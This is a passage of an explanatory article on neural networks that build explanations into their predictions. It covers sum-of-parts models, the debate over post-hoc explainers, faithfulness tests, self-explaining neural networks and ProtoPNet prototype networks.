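# Models whose learned groupings serve as their explanations

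## What it means for a model's own grouping to be its explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Engineers show the network examples, such as photographs of birds paired with their names, and adjust the parameters until its outputs match the names. The finished function is often accurate, but nobody can tell from its millions of parameters why it gave a particular answer. That may not matter much for a film recommendation, but when the output bears on a diagnosis, a loan or a parole hearing, the people affected usually want a reason.

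The common way to explain a network's prediction is to apply a separate method, called a post-hoc explainer, to the finished network. The explainer estimates which parts of the input mattered to the prediction but plays no part in making it. LIME feeds the network many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the outputs. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory, to divide a prediction among the input's features. Grad-CAM, which is for image networks, weights the network's internal feature maps by how strongly the class score responds to each and combines them into a heat map over the image.

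The alternative is to build the network so that every prediction passes through something a person can inspect. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, sort such designs into five families, according to whether they explain predictions with feature contributions, transparent functions, concepts, prototypes or logical rules. Many of these designs, across the families, sort the parts of the input into groups and predict from the groups.

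Such a network usually begins with a backbone, an ordinary opaque network that turns the raw input into features. For a photograph, these are typically a list of numbers for each small patch. The network then groups parts of the input using learned units, which may be prototypes (stored examples of what a typical patch looks like), slots (vectors that each gather up part of the input), clusters, groups of features, specialist sub-networks known as experts, or named concepts. For each input it computes an assignment, which records which parts go to which unit and how strongly. Because the prediction depends on the assignment, the network has a built-in explanation, meaning one that a reader can take directly from quantities the network computes anyway.

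### What the sum makes exact

Many of these designs share a simple form. You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, write it as a sum over groups of features:

f(x) = θ₁(x)·h(x_G₁) + θ₂(x)·h(x_G₂) + … + θₘ(x)·h(x_Gₘ)

Here x is the input, G₁ to Gₘ are the groups, h(x_Gᵢ) is an output computed from group i, and θᵢ(x) is the weight that output receives for this particular input. The form generalises linear regression and builds on the self-explaining neural networks in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018). Some designs depart from it, for instance by keeping only one group.

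Suppose a picture is cut into four patches and a network scores it for the class "dog". Patches 1 and 2 go to group A, and patches 3 and 4 go to group B. Group A has weight 0.7 and output 3; group B has weight 0.3 and output −1. The score is 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × (−1) = 2.1 − 0.3 = 1.8.

A reader can see that group A contributed +2.1 to the score, group B contributed −0.3, and nothing else went into it. These numbers are the terms the network added up, not estimates. LIME estimates contributions from random variations of the input, so a second run can give a somewhat different answer.

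The sum still leaves much unexplained. It doesn't show why patches 1 and 2 ended up together, because the step that grouped them is itself a neural network. It also doesn't show what group A represents. A person who sees a dog's head in patches 1 and 2 will label the group "head", though the output of 3 may depend more on a collar, or on the lawn behind the ears. Information from different patches may also be mixed before the grouping happens. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem for attention, a mechanism that computes a weighted sum over internal representations of words. People read the weights as the importance of the words, but earlier layers can mix information or move it between positions before attention applies the weights. If the backbone in the dog example does the same, the features assigned to patch 1 may contain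 information about patch 4.

The explanation is also exact only for the computation that took place, while users mostly want to know what the network would do if the input changed. Suppose someone blacks out patches 3 and 4, which empties group B, and runs the network again. Subtracting group B's contribution from the original score suggests a new score of 2.1. But if the network always makes its weights add up to 1, all the weight moves to group A and the score becomes 3, so the estimate is 0.9 too low.

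### Rudin's argument and the reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave a reason to build these models even though post-hoc explainers work on any model, and later writers on both sides keep returning to it. In her account, a post-hoc explanation is a second model that approximates the first. If it matched the first model everywhere, it could replace it, so it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which cases those are.

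An approximation can match a model's outputs without matching its reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objected that age and criminal history correlate with race, so an approximation can use race and mimic the scores well even if COMPAS doesn't use it. Heat maps show where the relevant pixels are in a picture, but not what the network does with them. Rudin reproduces a case in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on one photograph of a dog look nearly identical.

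Rudin calls it a myth that models must give up accuracy to be interpretable, which is the usual defence of black boxes. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. She therefore proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. As a weaker measure, she proposed requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. She conceded that interpretable models take expertise to design, that finding the best one is often computationally hard, and that firms profit from secrecy.

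Rudin's case is strongest for data that arrive in meaningful columns, such as age and number of arrests. For images she claimed only that some forms of interpretability can be built into the model without loss of accuracy. The networks that group patches, words or graph nodes mostly work on data without such columns, so the Broward County result cannot be used to support them. They also aren't interpretable in the way a rule list is, because a person can read a list of three rules from top to bottom, while a grouping step on top of a backbone exposes only one part of the computation and leaves the rest opaque. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues make the same complaint about built-in designs generally.

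The usual reply to Rudin is practical. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, point out that post-hoc methods can explain a model after it has caused harm, when a court will ask for an explanation, and that they suit industries such as banking, where auditors examine a model after it is built. These methods also cannot lower a model's accuracy, because they don't change the model. Many companies start from a large pre-trained network and have no staff who could design an interpretable replacement. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, who build self-explaining models, concede that post-hoc explanation may be the only option for networks that are already trained.

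All of that is true, and it is a good reason to want post-hoc methods to work, but it is little evidence that they do, so Rudin's main point stands. A method that can run on every model may still be wrong about any of them. *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, a viewpoint paper in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, cites systematic disagreement between post-hoc explainers applied to the same model on the same cases. Unless the explainers are measuring different things, at most one of them can be correct.

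### Faithfulness, plausibility and the tests

Both camps are arguing about faithfulness, which is how well an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) insist on separating faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and who assumes the explanation is the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, worse than no explanation.

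Human approval of an explanation is no evidence that it is faithful. In one thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the model more when they saw highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Similarly, a bird expert's approval of a learned group shows only that the group is plausible.

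*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the snippets supporting each answer. It measures separately how well an explanation matches those markings and how faithfully it reflects what the model relied on. On movie reviews, a network's attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME's scores did (0.417 against 0.280, on a measure where random scores got 0.259). But removing the words that LIME ranked highest cut the network's confidence by more, 0.187 on average against 0.129 for attention, so by that test LIME's scores were the more faithful explanation.

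Nearly all such tests remove something and observe the output. A highlighted part of the input is sufficient if the prediction stays roughly the same when everything else is removed. It is necessary if changing it alters the prediction, though definitions of necessity vary. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) counts how often changing one feature alone can flip the answer. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) has a stricter requirement, that removing the part should return the output to what the model gives on average with no information about the input. DeYoung and colleagues call the drop in confidence after removal "comprehensiveness".

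Insertion and deletion tests do the same thing in steps. Both tests in *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) start from an explanation that ranks pixels by importance. The deletion test removes pixels from the most important down and plots the probability of the predicted class. A good ranking makes this probability fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. The insertion test adds pixels in the same order to a blurred copy of the image, and a larger area is better.

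An invented example shows how the tests can give different results. A classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for "dog". An explanation ranks the photograph's four patches, with two patches of the head first, then the body, then some grass.

| Patches added or removed, in ranked order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: probability of "dog" as patches appear | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
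| Deletion: probability of "dog" as patches disappear | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The head alone gives a probability of 0.87, so it is sufficient. Without the head the probability is still 0.84, so the head is hardly necessary, because the body carries the same evidence. The area under the insertion curve is about 0.72, which is respectable, and the area under the deletion curve is about 0.61, which is poor. Both results are correct, but a paper that reported only the insertion result could claim success.

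The tests have their own weakness, because altering a picture can make it look unnatural. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that if the first region to appear on a blank canvas is oval, the classifier may label it "balloon". The probability then reflects the region's shape, but the test still counts it for or against the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats all tests of this family as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose results can change from one task or model to the next.

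Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even exact built-in explanations need testing. They treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim to be verified with the same tests and to the same standard as any post-hoc method. They point to attention, which researchers took to be interpretable by nature until experiments cast doubt on it. They also ask for degrees of faithfulness rather than a yes or no, since almost any explanation fails on some input. Researchers have not always tested built-in explanations this way. For models that pick out a snippet of text and predict from the snippet alone, DeYoung and colleagues reported only agreement with human markings, because they considered such models faithful by construction.

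### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs, 2026) sets out a more detailed standard with five conditions. These conditions apply to a particular kind of explanation together with a particular set of interventions, which are changes someone might make to the input or to the learned units. The first network above, with its score of 1.8, illustrates each condition.

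*Nativeness* requires that the things the explanation mentions take part in computing the output. Groups A and B do because they are the terms of the sum. LIME instead fits a simple model that takes no part in computing the output.

*Agreement* requires the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention. If Δ is the observed change in the output and Δ̂ is the change the explanation implies, then |Δ − Δ̂| must stay below a stated tolerance. Setting group B's output to zero, with the weights held fixed, raises the score from 1.8 to 2.1, as its contribution of −0.3 implies. Blacking out patches 3 and 4 should also raise the score by 0.3, but it raises the score by 1.2. The explanation passes for the first intervention but fails for the second, so a claim of faithfulness is incomplete unless it specifies the intervention.

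*Validity* requires that the interventions be of a kind included in the network's training. If this network was never trained on images with blacked-out patches, its score of 3 is an extrapolation, and the failure just described may reflect how it responds to black squares more than how it recognizes dogs. Training on partly masked inputs is one remedy.

*Interpretation* requires that the human description of a unit accurately describe what the unit encodes. *Coverage* requires that the units together account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and that the remainder be reported. Without the coverage requirement, a network could route 0.2 of its score through named concepts and 1.6 through an unlabelled remainder, and the contributions would still add up exactly to the score.

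The Guide Labs team call the first three conditions together causal faithfulness, and the last two semantic faithfulness. Their example of the difference is a unit labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The unit's numerical contribution can be exactly right, and can correctly predict what happens when someone turns the unit down, while the label misleads readers. This is a case of leakage, in which a unit passes on information beyond what its label or picture shows. Calculations on the contributions cannot reveal it.

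Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs build such models, including Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts. They designed that layer to meet the conditions, so they are not neutral judges. They claim a guarantee only for specified questions, and most of the network remains as opaque as any other. The conditions are still useful for assessing other people's designs, because a design can meet some and miss others. The architecture usually ensures nativeness. Testing agreement and validity requires experiments, and testing interpretation requires people to describe what they see in a unit before anyone tells them its name.

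## Self-explaining neural networks, which add up weighted concepts

A self-explaining neural network predicts with a weighted sum, and the terms of the sum serve as its explanation. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) credits Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) with introducing the idea under that name. Other researchers had already built networks that justified their outputs, for instance by comparing an input with stored prototypes. The 2018 paper gave a general form that covers many such designs, and it set conditions a network must meet for its sum to be read as an explanation.

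### From a linear model to learned concepts

Self-explaining neural networks start from linear regression, f(x) = θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀. People can interpret this model because its inputs are measurements with known meanings, each coefficient θᵢ gives the direction and size of one input's effect, and adding the effects keeps them separate. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola generalize this model in stages while trying to keep those properties.

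Self-explaining neural networks start from a linear model and let its weights depend on the input, so that f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx, where a neural network computes the weights θ(x) for each case. The model could then give prior arrests more weight for a young defendant than for an old one.

They then replace the raw inputs with concepts. A single pixel means little to a person, while a stroke or a texture means something. The model becomes

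f(x) = θ₁(x)·h₁(x) + θ₂(x)·h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)·hₖ(x)

where each hᵢ(x) is one number, the degree to which concept i is present. The concepts may be totals over groups of features (Sum-of-Parts later developed feature groups much further), filters that an expert designed, distances to prototypes, or features that the network learns. Finally, the sum may give way to another function, provided that it keeps the terms separate and never falls when a term rises. In the experiments it stayed a plain sum.

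The finished network has a concept encoder that computes the values h(x), a relevance network that computes the weights θ(x), and an aggregator that combines them. The explanation is the list of concept values with their weights, so the number of concepts, k, has to be small enough for a person to take in the list. The concept values are this design's assignment, but they are coarse because the encoder reads the whole image. A high value for concept 3 means that the image contains a lot of it, but doesn't show where.

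The network learns its concepts during training, whereas the developers of Steerling-8B name theirs in advance. A decoder rebuilds the input from the concept values alone, and training penalizes the reconstruction error, which pushes the concepts to keep the information in the input. A sparsity term pushes most concept values towards zero, so that each input needs only a few concepts and the concepts overlap less.

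### Why the weights need a penalty

Weights that change with the input don't work like linear coefficients. For example, a network with a single nonzero input x and a constant output of 10 can be written as θ(x)·x, with the weight θ(x) = 10/x. At x = 2, the explanation shows a weight of 5 and a contribution of 5 × 2 = 10. When x rises to 3, the weight drops to about 3.33 and the output stays at 10, whereas a fixed coefficient of 5 would raise it to 15. The explanation gives the exact output but is useless for predicting how the output changes with x. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concede that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any other deep network.

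Their remedy is a robustness penalty, which training adds to the classification error:

‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₓʰ(x)‖

The first term, ∇ₓf(x), is the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each input. The Jacobian, Jₓʰ(x), is a table of how each concept responds to the same changes. Multiplying it by the weights gives the response the output would have if the weights stayed fixed. The penalty is the gap between these two responses. For the constant network at x = 2, the actual response is 0 and the fixed-weight response is 5, so the penalty is 5. For f(x) = 5x, both responses are 5, so the penalty is 0.

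The full training objective is the classification loss, plus λ times the robustness penalty, plus ξ times the reconstruction loss. A larger λ makes the weights more trustworthy as local coefficients but makes the model less flexible. Alabdallah, Hamed and colleagues (2024) note in *CoxSE* that very high values turn a model with raw inputs into a linear one. The penalty concerns only small changes around the inputs seen in training, so it doesn't justify predictions about large changes, such as blacking out half a picture.

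It also makes training slow, because every training step has to compute a gradient and then differentiate through it. In *A Framework to Learn with Interpretation*, Parekh, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2020) trained the 2018 design and their own alternative, FLINT, for the same number of passes on the same machine. On handwritten digits, the 2018 design took 2,311 seconds and FLINT took 518.

### Three requirements and the 2018 results

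Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola propose three criteria that any explanation should meet. *Explicitness* means people can understand the explanation immediately. *Faithfulness* means the relevance scores indicate true importance. *Stability* means similar inputs receive similar explanations.

They first checked accuracy. On MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits, the network reached 99.11% with no robustness penalty and 98.7% with the heaviest penalty they tried. On the COMPAS data, the task was to predict the proprietary risk score from a defendant's record. After they removed records that contradicted most of their duplicates, the network reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs, it scored 78.56%, which they called on par for networks of that size. These are small networks from 2018, and the scores matter now only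 as evidence that the added structure did little to reduce accuracy on easy data.

They tested faithfulness by removing features one at a time and correlating the change in the predicted probability with the relevance scores. In this design, setting a weight to zero deletes its term and changes the sum by exactly that term. This makes the test easier for the network's own scores than for the estimates of LIME and SHAP.

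Stability was the main claim. For an input x, they searched its neighbourhood for the input x′ that makes this ratio largest:

L̂(x) = ‖explanation(x) − explanation(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

A low value means that no nearby input gets a very different explanation. Post-hoc methods have no concepts, so for them the denominator is the distance between the raw inputs. On one image of a 7, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measured 0.01 for their own network, 6.23 for LIME, and 1.66 for occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records the effect. Among methods that trace the output back to the pixels, they measured 0.91 for integrated gradients and between 1.35 and 1.45 for three others. Across the digits and several tabular datasets, where they also tested SHAP, their network was consistently the most stable. In one COMPAS example, two defendants differed only in the column for race, and the network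 trained with the penalty gave them consistent explanations.

The gap is large, but the comparison isn't like for like, because the training penalty directly encourages this kind of stability and the ratios being compared have different denominators. The ratio also depends on the scale of the scores, which is why Alabdallah and colleagues later compared the angle between explanations. In one respect the test was stricter for the self-explaining network, since the search for its worst case could use gradients, while the search for LIME's was limited to 40 trials. Stability alone is also weak evidence that an explanation is good, since a method that gave every input the same explanation would get the best possible score, zero.

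### Whether people can recognise the concepts

Readers can't interpret a weight on "concept 3" without knowing what concept 3 represents. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola showed each concept as a grid of the training images with the highest values for it. In a digit network with five concepts, the grid for concept 3 seemed to show diagonal strokes, mostly from 7s, and the grid for concept 4 showed stylised 2s. On CIFAR-10, the images in each grid shared dominant colours and patterns, such as stripes. When the network mistook a deer for a ship, its explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer".

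These readings were the authors' own and were not tested on other people. A grid of images can also be read in several ways, because images that share a diagonal stroke may share thickness or slant too. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) made a more systematic check by training a five-concept network on MNIST and correlating each concept with four that people had named: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. Three of the five had a good match, including one that correlated at 0.71 with vertical lines. The other two matched none of the four well. They might encode something sensible that was not on the list, but a reader of the explanation would still have no word for them.

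Self-explaining networks were harder to use on larger images. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, tried to explain driving decisions from street scenes but could not run the original design at all, because it had many parameters and the Jacobian took too much computation. An earlier modification ran, but its concepts were hard to interpret. *C-SENN* added contrastive learning, which trains the network to give similar concept values to scenes with the same correct action and different values to other scenes. The average F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances misses against false alarms, rose from 0.539 to 0.618, slightly above the 0.610 of a network trained on human concept labels.

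The new concepts focused on smaller regions, such as the foot of each object, but correlated little with the 21 concepts that human annotators had marked. Sawada and Nakamura suggest that such concepts could lead to new insights. They could just as well be shortcuts, and we can't tell which from the correlations. Sawada and Nakamura also had to use Grad-CAM to find which part of the image a concept responded to, so a reader needs a post-hoc explainer to learn what the concepts in this built-in explanation mean.

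### Stable weights on unstable concepts

The stability ratio treats the weights alone as the explanation and divides their change by the change in the concepts. But people also see the concepts, and if a tiny change to the image makes the concept values jump, the denominator grows and the score improves.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, exploited this gap. They trained a 12-concept network on MNIST with the original code, then searched for small changes to an image that would keep the prediction but move the concept values towards those of a different digit. In their main example, an altered 9 still looked like a 9 and was classified as one, but its concept values resembled those of a 2, while the weights hardly changed. Across the test set, altered images were typically closer in concept values to an image of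 another digit than unaltered images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit.

They ran a similar attack on PrototypeDL, an early network that classifies by distance to learned prototypes. Its weights are constants, so it is perfectly stable by the 2018 measure. Yet an altered 2 ended up nearest to a prototype of a 0, while the network still classified it as a 2.

Someone has to construct such changes deliberately, and ordinary noise may do far less harm. The attack still disproves the general claim of robustness, because the penalty never constrained the encoder. Zheng and colleagues proposed training on attacked images or adding a stability condition for h(x) itself.

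### Reproductions and the shuffling test

A public code repository, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, reproduces the 2018 paper. Its developers came close to the paper's reported accuracies, with 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. They found that the model "rarely generates good explanations" and that enforcing stability reduced accuracy more than the original paper had reported. Their extension, DiSENN, replaces the concept encoder with a variational autoencoder, a type of network that can be trained to keep its learned factors independent of one another.

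*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about another extension, explains why the encoder is the weak part. Training it to rebuild the input rewards it for storing everything in the concepts, including details irrelevant to the answer, and doesn't force each concept to represent a single idea. The post's VaeSENN first learns "style", such as the slant of a digit, in a separate autoencoder, so that the concepts don't have to include it. Accuracy stayed about the same, and small changes to the concept values produced more recognisable digits, but the developers saw no clear improvement in how separate the concepts were.

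The most damaging result comes from a test of whether the network uses its concepts at all. Parekh and colleagues shuffled the concept values for each input in trained networks, leaving the weights unchanged. If the prediction depends on which concepts are present, accuracy should fall sharply.

| Dataset | Accuracy of a plain network (%) | Accuracy of the self-explaining network (%) | Points lost after shuffling its concepts |
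|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 98.9 | 98.4 | 0.5 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.4 | 84.2 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 84.7 | 77.8 | 17.5 |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 85.3 | 85.5 | 0.3 |

Shuffling the values made almost no difference to the self-explaining network on digits and sketches. FLINT, whose interpreter uses fixed weights, lost between 74 and 88 points in the same test. Parekh and colleagues were promoting FLINT, and a model with fixed weights is bound to lose more when the values are shuffled, but neither fact explains why the self-explaining network lost only half a point.

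This is probably because the relevance network takes the whole input and produces a separate set of weights for each class. It can recognise a 7 by itself and give every concept a high weight for "7", so the order of the concept values hardly matters. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola chose to put most of the model's capacity in the relevance network. The sum is still exact in such a case, and each term is part of the computation, but the evidence for the 7 is in the weights, while the reader is looking at pictures of the concepts.

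### Networks that keep the raw inputs

Some later users have dropped learned concepts. In *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation*, Nowosadko, Ruggeri and Terra (2025) trained a network at Ericsson Research to decide which base stations a phone should connect to. They used its 13 inputs, such as signal strength and the load on each station, directly as the concepts because explanations of learned concepts are "often dubious". In a simulation with three phones and three stations, the self-explaining network earned an average return of 1.805, compared with 1.803 for an ordinary network and 1.428 for the best rule of thumb. Raising λ lowered the return.

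The networks' explanations agreed strongly with two post-hoc methods, DeepLift and InputXGradient, but only weakly with GradientSHAP. The agreement with InputXGradient is poor evidence that the explanations are correct, because that method multiplies each input by the gradient, and the robustness penalty trains the networks' weights to equal the gradient. The two sets of explanations should therefore agree whenever the penalty has worked.

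Explanations are better tested on data where the right answer is known. Alabdallah and colleagues adapted the design to survival analysis, which predicts the time until an event such as death, and again used the raw inputs as concepts. They generated 50,000 artificial cases from a formula in which two of the three features interact. Their network, CoxSE, put 77.93% of comparable pairs in the right order of risk, about the same as an unrestricted network (77.92%). A network that adds up a separate function of each feature ordered only 70.84% correctly, because it cannot represent interactions. CoxSE's average explanations also ranked the features in their true order. On a simpler, purely linear dataset, the additive network predicted as well as the others but ranked the features wrongly, even though its contributions also summed exactly to its output.

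CoxSE did worse than the additive network at ignoring irrelevant inputs. On medium-sized datasets with two informative features and eight noise features, it gave the noise more influence than the additive network did. The two performed equally well only on very small or very large datasets. Alabdallah and colleagues attribute this to the relevance network, which computes every weight from all the features, so noise in one feature can change the weight on another.

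## ProtoPNet, which compares image patches with learned prototypes

A self-explaining network computes new weights for every input, so the evidence for a prediction can lie in the weights rather than in the concepts shown to the reader. ProtoPNet prevents this by using the same class weights for every image after training, so an image can change a score only through its similarity to a set of stored prototypes. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) modelled the design on how a birdwatcher justifies an identification, for example by pointing out that a bird's head looks like the head of a known species. Unlike the older PrototypeDL, which compared whole images with its prototypes and needed a decoder to draw the prototypes, ProtoPNet compares parts of images and takes each prototype from a real photograph.

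### From patches to a class score

ProtoPNet's backbone turns a 224-by-224-pixel photograph into a feature map, a 7-by-7 grid of cells that each hold between 128 and 512 numbers. A prototype is a list of as many numbers as one cell holds. The network for birds has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, or 2,000 in all.

For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² between the prototype's numbers and those in each of the 49 cells. It then converts each distance into a similarity:

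similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. With ε = 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.21 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.69. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities for each prototype. Each species' score is a weighted sum of these 2,000 values.

Suppose the photograph shows a clay-coloured sparrow, and consider two prototypes and three of the cells. The distances are invented.

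| Prototype | Cell over the head | Cell over the wing | Cell over a branch | Value kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a clay-coloured sparrow | d² = 0.02, similarity 3.93 | d² = 0.50, similarity 1.10 | d² = 0.90, similarity 0.75 | 3.93 |
| Head of a Brewer's sparrow | d² = 0.30, similarity 1.47 | d² = 0.60, similarity 0.98 | d² = 0.95, similarity 0.72 | 1.47 |

During the main part of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. The score for "clay-coloured sparrow" is 3.93 − 0.5 × 1.47 = 3.19, and the score for "Brewer's sparrow" is 1.47 − 0.5 × 3.93 = −0.50. A final stage of training pushes the weights between a prototype and other species towards zero, so that the network relies less on identifying a species by ruling out others. With those weights at zero, the scores are 3.93 and 1.47. For a real clay-coloured sparrow, Chen and colleagues report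 similarities of 3.954 and 1.447 to prototypes of the two species' heads.

ProtoPNet shows the prototypes that contributed most to its classification, each as a small picture beside the matching part of the new photograph. In Chen and colleagues' example of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matches a head prototype with a similarity score of 6.499, and its wing matches a wing prototype with a score of 4.392.

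### How a prototype gets its picture

The training photographs are labeled only by species, with no markings for parts such as heads or wings. Besides the usual penalty for wrong answers, training includes a cluster term, which pulls at least one cell of every photograph close to a prototype of its own species, and a separation term, which keeps the cells away from the prototypes of other species.

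This leaves each prototype at a point in feature space that matches no actual image. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with the nearest cell from any training photograph of the same species, a step they call projection. The prototype is then identical to the features of a real patch, so a picture of that patch can represent it.

Projection could change the network's answers, but Chen and colleagues prove that if the prototypes move only slightly, no species' score shifts toward a wrong answer by more than m·log((1 + δ)(2 − δ)). Here m is the number of prototypes per species, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how far they may move. The product inside the logarithm is always above 2, so with ten prototypes per species the bound is above 6.9 points. A correct prediction is then guaranteed to stay the same only if the winning species leads by about 13.9 points or more. The proof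 also assumes that the weights between a prototype and other species are exactly zero.

On cropped photographs of birds, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes, and it was more accurate with two of the six backbones. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets brought accuracy to 84.8%, close to the better opaque networks of the time, but tripled the number of prototypes in the explanation.

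### What the box leaves out

To draw a prototype, ProtoPNet stretches the 7 by 7 map of similarities to the size of the photograph and puts a box around the 5% of pixels with the highest similarity. In a photograph of this size, those pixels cover an area of about 50 by 50 pixels.

The box is drawn as if each cell in the grid described the part of the photograph at the same position. But each layer of the backbone mixes information from neighbouring positions, and by the last layer a cell may draw on the whole image. Meinert, Schlinge and colleagues (2025), in *ProtoMask*, cite this as a finding of Xu-Darme and colleagues (2023), and add that a change outside the highlighted region can alter the prototype's score. ProtoPNet's sum is a built-in explanation, but its pictures come from a separate drawing step that estimates which pixels mattered. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive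 Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, call this step post-hoc. Xu-Darme and colleagues compared several ways of drawing the pictures and recommended replacing the stretched map with other methods for finding the relevant pixels.

Sacha and colleagues (2024) test the box directly by changing the photograph only outside it and measuring how much the prototype's similarity score and the box's location change. If the similarity falls from 5.0 to 3.5, the relative change is 30%, and if the new box shares 60% of the combined area with the old one, the location change is 40%. Both changes should be near zero if the box contains everything the prototype responds to.

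Schlinge and colleagues ran a version of this test with light random noise. To draw the pictures, they used prototypical relevance propagation, which traces a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. The results were mixed even with this more careful method. ProtoPNet's prototypes responded to wider regions than the pictures showed, as one would expect if each cell depends on most of the image.

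### What counts as similar

Even a correctly drawn box doesn't show what the two patches have in common, because the network compares lists of numbers rather than the pictures a reader sees. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the explanation works only if the network rates patches as similar exactly when a person would. They trained ProtoPNets with three backbones and found cases where the network rated patches as similar but a person would not, and cases of the reverse.

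In one experiment they added noise to part of a photograph, changing each pixel by no more than 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little to see. A prototype of a bird's head had matched the head in the clean photograph, but after the change it matched the stomach with a higher similarity. The network still classified the species correctly. The result resembles Zheng and colleagues' attack on PrototypeDL, in which a digit kept its correct label while its nearest prototype showed another digit.

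In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues used JPEG compression instead of deliberately designed noise. They saved the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, as might happen when a dataset comes from several sources. They then tested the network on new photographs of those species, in compressed and original versions that look almost the same. Accuracy and similarity to the best-matching prototype were both much lower on the originals. The network had been using traces of the compression to recognise species, but its explanations showed only pictures of bird parts.

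The JPEG result matters more in practice because medical images also vary with the scanner and its settings. Most people would also find a bad match harder to spot in a scan than in a photograph of a bird. Hoffmann and colleagues illustrate both effects with examples and do not dispute that such explanations are often useful. Training on altered images made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate.

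### Birds explained with pictures of cars

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) tested how much a prototype's picture matters to the network. They used ProtoViT, a successor to ProtoPNet whose backbone is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small tiles. Each ProtoViT prototype can combine up to four tiles. They took ProtoViTs trained to recognise birds, replaced every prototype with the most similar patch from photographs of cars, and adjusted the final weights.

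The best of these networks classified birds with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.2% when it used bird prototypes. Accuracy fell from 86.1% to 83.6% for the largest of the three networks and from 84.5% to 77.8% for the smallest. The explanations were absurd. For example, one network identified a least auklet, a small seabird, mainly because its eye resembled a car's headlight, with a similarity score of 3.23 out of 4.

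A network with 2,000 prototypes can use them as reference points in feature space. The distances from a bird image to enough of these points locate it quite precisely, whatever the prototypes depict, and the final weights then link locations to species. A prototype can therefore help classify a bird without having the meaning that its picture suggests. Such a prototype meets the Guide Labs condition of nativeness but not that of interpretation.

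Baniecki and Biecek conclude that such networks are at most explainable and not interpretable. Their experiment does not fully support this. They chose the car patches for their closeness to the original prototypes, and some pairs share a visible property, such as an orange bird part and an orange car. Such a prototype may well encode "orange", a real visual feature, though not the body part a reader would name. Also, nobody would deploy a network with car prototypes. The experiment does show that high accuracy is not evidence that the pictures mean what they seem to mean. A plausible match is also weak evidence, because people tend to see the resemblance they expect, a bias that user studies of prototype networks have also found.

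### Whether prototypes are parts of objects

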